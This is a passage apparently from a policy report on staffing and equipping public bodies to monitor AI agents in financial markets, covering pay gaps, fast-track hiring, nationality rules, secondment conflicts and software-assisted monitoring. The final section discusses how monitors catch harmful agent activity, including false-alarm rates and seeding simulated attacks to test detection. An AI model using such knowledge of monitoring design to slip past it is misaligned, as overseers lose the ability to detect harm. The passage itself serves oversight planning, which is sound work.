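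The FCA is much larger, with several thousand employees, but many of them do work unrelated to agents. A fair comparison would need the number of staff who analyse trades, work as economists or study AI models.

The figures for the other three bodies do not separate these professions either. "Technical" staff may include security engineers as well as machine-learning researchers, and the Commission names cybersecurity explicitly. The totals therefore do not show how many economists or surveillance analysts each body lacks. Governments could publish a breakdown by profession with little effort, and they would need one before deciding whom to recruit.

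### Pay, hiring and secondments

AI researchers are expensive to hire. Transformer found AI Office vacancies paying between $55,000 and $120,000 in 2025, while technical staff at leading AI companies could earn over $1 million. IFP's budget for CAISI is based on salaries of about $195,000. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told Congress in July 2026 that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more in the private sector, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

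Economists and market analysts mostly work for organizations such as banks, exchanges and universities, and probably cost less to hire than leading AI researchers. It may therefore be easier for an evaluation institute to hire economists than for a financial regulator to hire AI researchers. This gives the institute an advantage in skills, though it would still lack the regulator's data and powers.

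AISI also pays less than AI companies, but it can offer more than a typical civil service salary and hires quickly. According to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), AI specialists expect to start work about a week after applying, while civil service posts normally require open competition. The commission, which enforces that requirement, let AISI fill certain specialist posts without it. AISI had to interview candidates several times and report on how it used the exception. The commission has since extended this approach to other organisations, so a new monitoring body might be able to use it too.

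Nationality rules also affect hiring. AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for many technical posts, while the AI Office requires EU citizenship. NIST advertised a CAISI research post open only to US citizens. The AI Office's recruitment took several months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited.

Kratsios wants talented people to join CAISI for "tours of duty". A researcher can design a test in a year and leave others to run it, but short stays suit continuous monitoring less well because analysts need to know what normal activity looks like and remember earlier false alarms. A monitoring body could employ its market and network analysts permanently and bring in AI specialists for shorter periods.

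A monitoring team could also bring people in through secondments. GovExec (2026) describes the US Tech Force, through which companies such as Oracle, Meta and Palantir lend staff to the government while keeping their jobs open. Similar secondments could give the team recent knowledge of agents. But an engineer who expected to return to Meta might have to investigate Meta's agents or read a competitor's confidential records. The team could keep seconded staff off such cases, though this would be difficult when one incident involved many companies.

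Public bodies can also lend staff to one another. IFP mentions temporary assignments from other agencies but considers them too piecemeal to support even a small CAISI. But if the FCA lent AISI a market surveillance analyst for a year in exchange for a model tester, both would learn something they would not learn by hiring from an AI company.

### Using AI to watch agents

Agents act so fast that software will have to do most of the monitoring. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) reports that financial authorities are exploring AI systems that search market data, transactions and text for emerging risks in real time. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that weaker AI systems might help oversee stronger ones, but want more research on whether this would be safe.

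Suppose a monitor receives records of a million interactions a day, ten of them harmful. Its software catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, producing about 1,000 false alarms a day. If one person can review 50 alerts a day, the monitor needs about 20 reviewers. Software that wrongly flagged only 0.01% would reduce this to two or three.

The remaining staff would have the harder job of finding out what the software had missed. A random sample of 1,000 unflagged interactions would have only about a 0.1% chance of including the one harmful case. Staff would do better to plant simulated attacks among the records and count how many the software caught. Evaluation institutes already know how to design such tests. Supervisors would have to supply realistic examples of fraud or market abuse. They would also have to supply the records, which they would first need to get from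 companies.
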